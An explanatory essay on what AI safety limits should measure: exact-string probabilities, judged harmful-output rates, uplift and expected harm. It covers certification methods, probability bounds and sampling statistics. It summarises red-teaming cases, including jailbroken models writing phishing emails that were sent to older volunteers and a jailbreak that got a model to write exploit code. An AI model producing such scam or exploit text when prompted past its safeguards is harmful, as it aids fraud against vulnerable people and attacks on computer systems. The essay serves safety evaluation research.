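# What a safety limit on a language model should limit: token-sequence probabilities, uplift, harm or severity

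## From a model's output to harm in the world

A language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous amount of human writing, that writes text in response to text. It can help with ordinary tasks such as drafting letters, explaining diseases and writing software, but it can also draft a fraudulent letter, explain a poison or write software that breaks into other people's computers. Anyone who releases such a model accepts some chance that it will help someone do damage. A safety limit is an attempt to cap that chance, but people who work on AI safety disagree about which quantity to limit.

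Thomas Dullien, a security researcher who writes as halvar.flake, treats safety as a problem in probability. In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs*, posted on the blog ADD / XOR / ROL in July 2025, he objects to talk of a model's "ethics" or "values" because he sees a model as a mathematical function that generates sequences of words. He argues that developers need a way to calculate how likely a model is to produce "certain undesirable sequences" and to show that the probability stays below some limit, ideally expressed as one undesirable sequence in a given number of runs.

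Dullien acknowledged that nobody can say what "undesirable" means "except by example", so developers collect examples and counterexamples and nudge the model away from the bad ones. The calculation therefore has no defined set of sequences to add up. He also counted sequences as undesirable for two reasons. People would rather a machine did not write some of them at all. Others are undesirable because of what happens when a person or another computer system interprets them, and nobody can identify those just by reading them.

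The quantity does not depend on Dullien's views about vocabulary. Sean Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, defended describing models in human terms while agreeing that they are predictors of language sequences. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) took up the same target in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, designing a training method to make undesired outputs rarer. They noted that earlier methods with this aim typically made the model's average answer worse.

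### Sampling text and putting a number on it

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are short units of text, often whole common words and sometimes punctuation marks or fragments of rare words. Given a prompt, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again from the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. After the words "Your parcel is", a model might give "delayed" a probability of 50% and "ready" 30%, with the rest divided among thousands of other tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce different text each time, so claims about what a model will write usually have to be stated as probabilities.

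The probability of one exact token sequence is easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, but a fraudulent letter is harder because it can be worded in an astronomical number of ways. Both probabilities also depend on the prompt, so neither has a definite meaning unless the prompt, or collection of prompts, is stated. Dullien pointed out that for any undesirable sequence short enough to fit in the model's context window, somebody can choose a context that makes it as likely as possible.

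People often confuse estimates with bounds. An estimate is a best guess from limited evidence. For example, if a tester runs 1,000 prompts and finds three harmful answers, the estimated rate is 0.3%. A bound is a value that the quantity has been shown not to exceed (an upper bound) or not to fall below (a lower bound). A standard statistical calculation on the tester's results gives an upper bound of about 0.8% at 95% confidence. That bound holds only for prompts drawn the same way, so it doesn't apply to someone who searches for prompts that produce harmful answers. Some bounds come from proof instead. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) develops a guarantee about text outside the intended subject for models with narrow jobs, such as customer support.

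A threshold is a decision about how much is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. If a regulator set a threshold of 0.5% for harmful answers, the model would pass if the rule applied to the tester's estimate of 0.3% and fail if it applied to the upper bound of 0.8%.

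### The chain, and one email that travels down it

Several events separate a prompt from any damage, and each quantity that people have proposed to limit relates to a different event. The table uses the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into clicking a harmful link or handing over money or passwords.

| Link in the chain | In the phishing case | Quantity a limit could apply to |
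|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Someone asks for an email | None directly, though every later figure depends on the prompts |
| Token sequence | The model writes one exact email | String probability: the chance that the model answers a given prompt with exactly that sequence |
| Content as a judge sees it | A person, classifier or other model labels the email harmful or not | Harmful-output rate: the chance of a "harmful" label, for a stated judge and stated prompts |
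| What the reader learns | The sender gains usable text | Uplift: the increase in the sender's ability to do harm, compared with a baseline of what the same person could do without the model |
| Misuse attempt | The sender mails it to a list of targets | Number of attempts, one input to a risk model |
| Success | A target clicks and enters bank details | Chance of success per attempt, which uplift raises |
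| Damage | Money leaves the account | Expected harm (average damage per year) and severity (how bad an event is if it happens) |

Suppose a user asks a model for a short, friendly email telling club members that their annual dinner has moved, with a link to confirm attendance. The exact wording the model writes had a tiny probability, and another run would give different wording that works just as well. A judge who reads the email sees a club notice. If the user is the club secretary, the members receive the email and go to the dinner.

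If a thief asked for the email, the same text could lead to harm. It helps a thief who writes poor English a good deal, but a practised fraudster gains almost nothing from it. When the thief sends it to the membership list, a spam filter may stop it, and most readers may ignore it. Even if some click, a bank may still refuse the transfer.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) followed real emails much of the way from a model's output to harm. They first put 240 requests for scam messages to six leading models and had another model judge the responses. They also got round models' safeguards to produce 268 emails, which they sent to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. A count of harmful outputs would treat all 268 emails alike, since presumably all were harmful by the rule the judge applied in the first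 experiment, yet only 12 led to a click. The success rate also varied by model, from 8 of 91 emails by Meta's models to none of 40 by DeepSeek's, although with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance.

Participants who clicked landed on a page explaining the study, so the experiment did not measure harm. They also knew they were taking part in research on emails, which may have made them warier than usual. One of them, a retired physician of 85, told the researchers he or she had nearly lost money in a real scam before the bank declined the transaction. No comparison group received emails that people had written unaided, so the 11% is a success rate and does not measure uplift. For the same reason, the study does not supply a conversion factor, which is the added probability of a harmful event for each harmful output that a would-be attacker obtains. Americans aged 60 and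 over reported nearly $4.9 billion in losses to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite, but the study does not show what share of such losses a language model adds.

Risk modelling estimates those missing numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it as breaking a path from hazard to harm into measurable steps and estimating each one. Many companies use something simpler called a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. A model has its abilities before anyone types a prompt, so a capability threshold applies at an earlier point than anything in the table.

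### Two complaints that pull in opposite directions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against output limits in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They wrote that phishing emails "are just regular emails". The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. An attacker leaves out the context that would reveal the email's purpose.

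Narayanan and Kapoor added that an answer that looks dangerous may change nothing. Information on making pathogens was already on the internet, and a would-be bioterrorist's hard problems were obtaining materials, growing cultures without infection and spreading the result. Answers that look harmless may also do real harm. They cited research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy far more than false ones did, so a propagandist could get accurate summaries from a model that never writes a falsehood and add the misleading frame afterwards. On this view, a limit on outputs blocks harmless work and lets harmful work through, and a stricter limit would block more harmless work without solving the other problem.

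Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) observed in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, ends as soon as the model produces harmful content. The testers rarely find out what a person could do with that content, or what the same person could have done with a search engine.

The argument has limits, which its proponents partly concede. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that some material, such as sexual imagery of children, is wrong whatever anyone does with it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, defended model-level safeguards as one tool among several. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is also mainly about people misusing text. When software executes a model's output directly, as with an AI agent that types commands into a computer, the token sequence is already an act, and no person has to use it before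 it takes effect. Dullien had this case in mind when he described a "randomized sequence generator fed into your shell" (the shell is the program that carries out typed commands).

One objection to a limit on harm is that nobody can check it. A sceptic can quickly rerun a test of a model's outputs and compare results. But a claim that a model will add fewer than ten deaths a year depends on guesses about how many people will try to misuse it, how skilled they are, how often they will fail and what they would have done without it. A developer who dislikes the result can adjust any of those guesses. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled kind of limit, yet they call current AI risk estimates "highly unreliable" and warn that such thresholds may tempt companies to produce low estimates. They recommend using risk thresholds to inform release decisions, but not to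 determine them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in its discussion of biological and chemical weapons, places the main gap in evidence between demonstrated capabilities and estimates of risk. Studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive, and restricted by law and ethics. It remains unclear whether existing tests overstate or understate the danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that real tasks have fuzzy goals and hard-to-measure outcomes, which test environments struggle to imitate. Risk estimates for common harms can be partly checked against yearly figures. If a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage from cyberattacks and the figures do not change, its makers can see that something is wrong. But these figures arrive only after the language model's release, and there are none for a catastrophe that has never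 happened.

### What the choice does to a release decision

The evidence needed to decide whether to release a model depends on which quantity the safety limit restricts. A limit on harmful outputs requires thousands of prompts and a judge to assess the responses, while a limit on uplift requires experiments with human participants. A limit on expected harm requires those experiments and assumptions about attackers.

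Tests cost more the further they follow the path from output to harm, so it helps to know when an early test is enough. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) examine how much testing European regulators may fairly demand. They argue that a test must take account of the path from model to harm, because only some of an output's effects are harmful, and they suggest starting with cheap tests. A model that plainly fails a simplified hacking task is unlikely to manage a real attack. Success is only weak evidence of danger, so it calls for a more realistic and more expensive test.

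A dispute in June 2026 showed how much the choice of what to limit can affect whether a model is judged safe. Three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, and had used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

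Anthropic based its defence on uplift. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that other public models could do the same, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Tom's Hardware reported a different account from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted.

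Anthropic's remedy was a new classifier, an automated filter on outputs that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent programming requests. Measured by uplift, the filter added little safety, but measured by the rate of harmful outputs, it fixed most of a flaw in the original release. The comparison with weaker models comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the public record does not show which measure officials had in mind. The settlement did not specify a measure either. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

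Uplift also depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published after the models returned, gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At that date no other tool could find the flaw, so the jailbreak would be rated severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be rated zero. A limit on string probability or on harmful outputs would give the same result on both dates. A limit on uplift is measured against a baseline that each new release can raise. If each model is compared with the one before, a series of models could all pass while the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

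## The probability of exact token sequences

The probability of one exact string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If x is the prompt and y is an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, the string probability is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The chain rule of probability gives the probability of an exact token sequence as the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose that after "Your parcel is" a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "delayed", then 0.2 to a full stop, then 0.9 to the end marker. The probability of that exact ending is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 9%.

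Calculating the probability of an existing text takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate it. Software feeds in the prompt and the answer together, and a single run of the model, called a forward pass, gives the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Dullien called this step trivial in his post on the blog ADD / XOR / ROL.

Adding up the probabilities of all the undesirable sequences is the hard part, because there are so many. The number of possible texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length, so a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write 32,000⁵⁰, or about 10²²⁵, different texts of 50 tokens. Even a tiny fraction of these is too many to list. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 10¹² texts that differ from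 one given 50-token passage in at most two tokens.

A smaller complication is that a model can often write the same text as several different token sequences. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) gives the example of "cat", which a model might write as "ca" and "t" or as "c" and "at". Scoring only one of these sequences misses part of the word's probability.

Exact sums are possible in special cases. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes training a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, to imitate a language model. Researchers could then calculate exactly how likely the imitation was to produce text that fits a pattern. But the answer is exact only for the imitation, and a program with a fixed, finite memory must be able to check the pattern as it reads from left to right. Such a program can check whether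 text contains one of ten given words, but not whether it explains how to commit tax fraud.

### Domain certification

Emde and colleagues' guarantee for models with narrow jobs avoids the sum. In one of their examples, a health service wants to be sure that no prompt will get its chatbot to help with tax fraud. They call the unwanted answers the forbidden set, F. To decide whether an answer belongs in F, they suggest asking whether anyone would try to obtain it and whether it could hurt anyone. A love poem may qualify, since users who want free poems would run up the company's computing bill. So only some of the answers in F are dangerous.

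Emde and colleagues define two guarantees. A model has an atomic certificate of size ε for an answer y if P(y | x) is at most ε for every possible prompt x, including prompts that an attacker has designed. It has a domain certificate of size ε if the same bound holds for every y in the forbidden set F. The size of a domain certificate is therefore set by the forbidden answer with the weakest atomic certificate. Nobody can list every answer in F, so in practice the researchers check a finite sample of off-topic texts and use the worst of them to represent the rest.

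An ordinary language model has no useful certificate of either kind. To get one, Emde and colleagues built a system called VALID from two models. The first, L, is a capable general model. The second, G, is a small "guide" trained only on text about the permitted subject. G scores an answer without looking at the prompt. The system works like this:

1. L drafts an answer y to the prompt x.
2. Software calculates L(y | x), the probability that L gives the draft, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives it.
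3. If the base-2 logarithm of L(y | x) / G(y) is at most k × n, where n is the number of tokens in the draft and k is a strictness setting, the user receives the draft.
4. Otherwise the software throws the draft away and L tries again, up to T times. If every draft fails, the user sees "Abstained".

Writing M for the whole system, the guarantee is

M(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏⁿ × T × G(y)

The proof has two cases. If y fails the test in step 3, the system never shows it, so its probability is zero. If y passes, L(y | x) is by definition at most 2ᵏⁿ × G(y). L drafts at most T responses, so the probability that the system shows y is at most T × 2ᵏⁿ × G(y). This bound does not depend on the prompt, so it also holds for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

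For a 20-token answer with k = 2 and T = 1, each token multiplies the bound by 2², or 4, times the guide's probability for that token. If the guide gives the tokens of an off-topic answer a typical probability of 0.01, the bound is 0.04²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. If it gives the tokens of an on-topic answer a typical probability of 0.3, the bound is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this bound doesn't restrict the on-topic answer, as the designers intended.

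The guide does not see the prompt, so it can't check whether a reply fits the question. Emde and colleagues point out that a tax chatbot's system might accept "Once a year" as a reply to someone who asks how often to shower, because it is a good reply to someone who asks how often a tax report is due. They also say that a small guide often cannot distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so the method can keep a model on its subject but probably can't make its answers on that subject good.

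To show how a company might choose ε, they imagine a system that handles 10 requests a second, or about 315 million a year, whose owner can tolerate one off-topic answer from the test set per year. That is a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per request, and they recommend a domain certificate of roughly 10⁻⁹.

### What certification cost in the tests

Emde and colleagues tried VALID on three subjects. Model sizes are in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

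| Permitted subject | General model | Guide model | Off-topic texts for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b, with extra training on the plays | 33.7 million parameters | Film reviews, other general text and a Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b, with extra training on the news | 109.3 million parameters | The same texts, plus news on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million parameters | General-knowledge questions and answers, without the medical categories |

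With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic texts on all three subjects had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. No prompt could make the system produce a particular one of those texts with a probability above one in ten billion.

Most long strings are improbable to begin with, so the researchers also examined how much of this was due to VALID. They divided the probability that L gave each text after an ordinary prompt by the certified maximum for the whole system. On the medical task, the median ratio was about 10²⁴, and 99% of the ratios were above a million. When they repeated the comparison on answers that L had written itself, the median was higher, at about 10³³. But for a tenth of those answers, the certified maximum was at least 10⁸ times larger than the probability L already gave them, so the certificate added nothing to what ordinary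 prompts showed.

A domain certificate is harder to get than most atomic certificates because it depends on the worst text in the sample. Short answers are a particular problem because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and with few tokens that product stays high. On the medical task, with one draft per question, the system had to reject 15% of on-topic answers to get a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵.

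Stricter certificates made the system less useful on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions. Emde and colleagues counted a question as correct only if L chose the right option and VALID also accepted a full written version of the right answer. L alone scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with 10⁻¹⁰. The 10⁻⁹ in their own example is near the strict end of that range, where scores are lowest. On medical questions from another test, MMLU, the score was 37.1% even at a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. Many of those questions were worded unlike the guide's training text, so VALID rejected correct medical answers as off topic.

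### Every string rare, the harm certain

A certificate of 10⁻⁹ limits the probability of each forbidden string separately. The chance of getting any forbidden string is the sum of their probabilities, so a company would be wrong to read the certificate as "one bad answer in a billion".

A model could comply with every request for tax fraud advice but word the advice differently each time. If each answer is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token it writes a probability of 0.5, the probability of any one answer is 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. That is far below 10⁻⁹, yet the user gets the advice every time, because there are 2²⁰⁰ such answers and their probabilities add up to 1. Even thirty choices between two equally likely words would put every answer below 10⁻⁹.

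Emde and colleagues write down the sum needed to limit the whole set F, but call it intractable because F is exponentially large and hard to describe. They limit the worst single string instead. Their example of a company with 10 requests a second treats that limit as if it covered the whole test set. If the test set held a million answers, each at the permitted probability of 10⁻⁹, one request in a thousand could produce a forbidden answer. That would be about 315,000 forbidden answers a year, when the owner had agreed to one.

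The same theorem does limit the probability of the whole set of forbidden answers if someone can add up the guide's probabilities for them. For answers of n tokens, the bound is 2ᵏⁿ × T times the guide's total probability for the set. With k = 2, T = 1 and n = 100, the multiplier is about 10⁶⁰, so proving a limit of 10⁻⁹ would require the guide's total to be below about 10⁻⁶⁹, which is too small for any amount of sampling to confirm.

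VALID may still stop most of the varied off-topic answers in practice. In the medical task, at the setting that best separated on-topic from off-topic texts, it rejected 99% of off-topic texts and 1% of on-topic ones. These rates were measured on a particular collection of texts, and the proof does not cover them.

Even when exact wording matters a great deal, a model can be much less likely to produce one exact token sequence than to produce nearly the same text. Cooper and colleagues measured this difference for memorization, in which a model reproduces passages from its training text, a concern for copyright and privacy. They gave models 50 tokens from *The Great Gatsby* and calculated the probability that the models would produce the next 50. For one passage, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of continuing with Fitzgerald's exact words and at least a 71.6% chance of producing a continuation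 within five small edits of them.

Counting only exact copies can understate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage. With a larger model, Llama 2 70B, the probability of an exact copy was below the researchers' cut-off of one in a thousand for 1,606 passages, but rose above it when near-copies were included. For 1,289 of these, the probability of an exact copy was zero. This can happen because the software drew each token from only the 40 most probable ones, so a single token outside the top 40 rules out the exact string. One passage whose exact-copy probability was below the cut-off had an 86.3% chance of being reproduced nearly word for word. In another case, the near-copy differed from the original only in the spacing around a dash.

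Copies of a famous novel are about the best case for string probabilities, because there is a single correct text to compare with. Instructions for a crime have no such text, and far more wordings would serve a criminal than would count as near-copies of a page.

### The prompt that already contains the answer

String probability can also be high when nothing bad has happened. If a user pastes a paragraph of dangerous instructions into the prompt and asks for it to be repeated, a model that follows instructions will produce that exact string with a probability near 1, but the user learns nothing because the text was already in the prompt. Almost any ordinary model would therefore violate a limit that applies to all prompts, for almost any string short enough to paste.

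Emde and colleagues reply that a certificate for all prompts ought to handle this, and that VALID does. They use a harmless sentence, "The cow drinks milk", and three prompts. One asks what a cow drinks, another asks which animal drinks milk, and the last tells the model to repeat the sentence. The last prompt makes the sentence most probable under L. The guide's score stays the same because the guide doesn't receive the prompt, so the ratio in step 3 goes up and VALID is more likely to reject the draft. An attacker who wants a particular forbidden string has to find a prompt that makes L *less* likely to write it, and even the best such prompt cannot raise the probability that VALID outputs the string above the bound.

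They also argue that the fair comparison is with the unconstrained model. For an ordinary L, the only bound anyone can certify is the trivial one, that its probability is at most 1, so a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ for every prompt is a large improvement. Their measured ratios probably understate the improvement because they were measured on ordinary prompts rather than the worst ones.

This is a good answer to the objection that the number is meaningless, but a weaker answer to the objection that it measures the wrong thing. When VALID refuses to repeat a paragraph that the user has just pasted, the probability of that string drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0, but the user is as dangerous as before. A system that refused to copy text but explained tax fraud in new wording to anyone who asked could satisfy the certificate for every prompt.

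### Adding up branches of the tree

Another approach calculates part of the sum. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents every answer the model could give to one fixed prompt as a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds one token and has a probability, and each complete path is one possible answer. The full tree has too many paths to build, but a program can build part of it.

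The method relies on a judge that can label unfinished text, and it assumes that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever the model adds later. When the judge labels a partial answer harmful, the program can therefore stop there and count the probability of reaching that point, which covers every possible continuation. The program adds up the probabilities of these harmful branches. The branches never overlap, and the unexplored parts of the tree can only increase the total, so the total is a proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer.

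The bound is tighter when the program finds harmful branches quickly. To guide the search, Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers from a model without restrictions and compare the patterns of activity these answers produce inside the model under test. The difference gives a direction associated with harm. The program extends the partial answers that are both probable and close to that direction. This rule of thumb can fail, but the bound would still be true, only lower than it could have been.

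They tested three models with up to about 14 billion parameters on requests such as ingredients for an explosive, tools for breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi and ways to rob a bank. With a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens per setting, the proven lower bounds ran from below 10⁻³⁹ to just over 10⁻⁶, apart from two settings where the search found nothing. Much of the range came from temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. For one model and one request, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the bound from about 10⁻³³ to 10⁻⁷. Most of the tests counted an answer as harmful if it contained a word from a list, even if the answer was full of warnings.

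Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of one harmful answer in a billion for each prompt. When Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, the proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was about 4 × 10⁻⁷. That is 400 times the threshold, so the model fails, and further testing with the same judge cannot change that. For Llama 3.1 8B and the Wi-Fi request, the proven lower bound was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, far below the threshold. But when the researchers sampled answers at the same settings, the same judge rated 5% to 10% of them harmful. The bound was so low because the search had found only a tiny fraction of the harmful branches.

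A lower bound on the probability of harmful output can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. A low value may mean either that harm is rare or that the search was poor. More computation can only raise the bound. A safety limit needs an upper bound, which must account for all the text the search has not covered.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates both bounds from the same kind of tree. The program always extends the most probable unfinished answer and keeps three running totals: the probability of finished answers that the judge accepts, the probability of those it rejects, and the probability of everything still unresolved. The rejected total is the lower bound on harm. The upper bound is the rejected total plus the unresolved total, as if the judge would reject everything unresolved.

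One comparison gave Nazeri and colleagues' method and BEAVER equal computing budgets on two models and two tasks, with 50 prompts each. Nazeri and colleagues' method proved between 6 and 20 prompts risky in each set and, by design, none safe. BEAVER proved between 8 and 47 risky and up to 22 safe. A prompt counted as safe if at least 90% of the probability went to acceptable answers, so one that produced a harmful answer one time in ten could still pass.

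The program often could not decide whether the model met even that modest standard, although answers were at most 32 tokens long, about two sentences. On 300 requests to complete computer code, it proved Qwen3-4B safe on 54 and risky on 103, and left 143 undecided, with about a quarter of the probability still unresolved on average. When Wadhwa and colleagues followed strings ten times rarer, the work grew about fivefold and 99 prompts remained undecided. To prove that the probability of harm is below one in a billion on a single prompt, the program would have to resolve all but a billionth of the probability.

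Varied wording also makes it hard to prove that a well-behaved model is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues examined a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 301 cases, the model's reasoning about a request for toxic text ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could prove the answer safe in only one. A refusal can be phrased in a great many ways, each too improbable for the program to follow, so their combined probability remained unresolved.

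The method works best when the forbidden strings are short and someone has a list of them. In a privacy test, the judge rejected any answer that contained one of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Answers were at most 16 tokens long, and 15 to 26 forward passes per prompt brought the two bounds within about four percentage points of each other on average. Across five models, answers containing a listed address made up roughly half of the probability. But the prompts had shown the model five other addresses from the same email domain. A person who saw those five could often have guessed the sixth, and the proven probability is the same whether the model revealed the address or completed the pattern.

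## The probability that an output is judged harmful

Nobody has a list of all the ways to explain tax fraud, so most safety tests use a judge instead of a list. The tester draws answers from the model, the judge labels each one harmful or harmless, and the tester counts the harmful ones. The count estimates the harmful-output rate. For a single prompt x, this rate is

R(x) = Σ P(y | x) × h(x, y)

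R(x) is the sum of P(y | x) h(x, y) over every possible answer y, where P(y | x) is the string probability and h(x, y) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not. The sum includes every answer the judge labels harmful, however it is worded. It has too many terms to calculate exactly, so string-level certificates limit the probability of single answers instead, but R(x) can be estimated by sampling.

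For a distribution of prompts, such as everything users type in a week, the harmful-output rate is the average of R(x) over prompts drawn from that distribution. Very different models can have the same average. One model might give a harmful answer to any prompt one time in a thousand. Another might always give a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand and always answer the rest safely. Both have a rate of 0.1%, but anyone who knows the second model's bad prompt can get a harmful answer in one attempt.

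Multiplying the rate by the number of requests gives the expected number of harmful outputs. At a rate of one in a million, a service with a million requests a day produces one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this calculation from 100 answers to each of 90 prompts. Broader definitions of failure, which also count gibberish or any answer that isn't a refusal, change both the totals and the ratio between models.

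### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester draws n independent answers and the judge labels none of them harmful. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this zero-failure rule the rule of three. With 300 clean answers the bound is 1%, and a bound of one in a million requires three million clean answers.

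Public test sets are too small to confirm very low rates of harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviews, the bound is 0.14%. A model with a true rate of one in a thousand would get through a 313-prompt test with no failures 73.1% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% requires about 3,000 prompts.

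When the judge finds harmful answers, testers can use a Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives lower and upper bounds for any number of failures. The zero-failure rule approximates its upper bound when there are no failures. If 10 answers in 10,000 are harmful, the estimate is 0.1% and the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Nazeri and colleagues point out that for rare events the lower bound is usually zero, because the sample contains no harmful answers. They also note that the interval holds only at the chosen confidence, so about one 95% interval in twenty may be wrong, whereas a bound from their tree search is proven.

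What the bound applies to also depends on what the tester sampled. Three thousand clean answers to one prompt give a bound of 0.1% for that prompt only. If the tester instead samples one answer to each of 3,000 prompts and all are clean, the same bound applies to the average over the distribution, but any single prompt in the set could still have a high rate.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

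Most tests draw only one or a few answers per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines what such tests miss. It uses 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without adding jailbreaks. One request asks how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their bank details.

Five open models answered each request once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and then 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

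| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests for which the judge rated at least one of 10,000 answers harmful, not the share of all answers rated harmful. A request that gets a harmful answer at a rate of only one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, so the model may still refuse a counted request almost every time.

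The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given them to more. For all five models, part of the increase with more samples may come from the judge's errors, since it is more likely to flag a harmless answer by mistake when it checks 10,000 answers than when it checks a few.

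### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive and still reveals little about rates below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, a long-established method for estimating rare events. The tester draws answers from a second model, Q, which is a version of the tested model that is more likely to give harmful outputs, and then corrects for having used the wrong model. Multiplying and dividing each term of R(x) by Q(y | x) gives

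R(x) = Σ Q(y | x) × [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] × h(x, y)

This is an average over answers drawn from Q, with each harmful answer weighted by how much likelier or less likely it is under the tested model. With n answers y₁ to yₙ drawn from Q, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x)] × h(x, yᵢ)

Both probabilities in the weight are string probabilities, which a forward pass through each model supplies.

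Suppose Q gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely under the tested model than under Q. Among 1,000 answers from Q, about 100 are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.001. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated rate of one in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the tested model would most likely contain no harmful answers.

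The estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can. It is also precise only if Q's harmful answers resemble the tested model's. If Q rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the tested model tends to produce, most estimates will be too low and an occasional one will be far too high.

In Angell and colleagues' tests, importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison can't confirm that the method works at much lower rates, because 10,000 ordinary samples give unreliable estimates there. The researchers also excluded requests for which those samples contained no harmful answers. One of their estimates, for a request to Phi-4, is 5 × 10⁻¹², far below any rate they could check. The method also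 requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so an outside tester can't use it on a model whose developer keeps them private.

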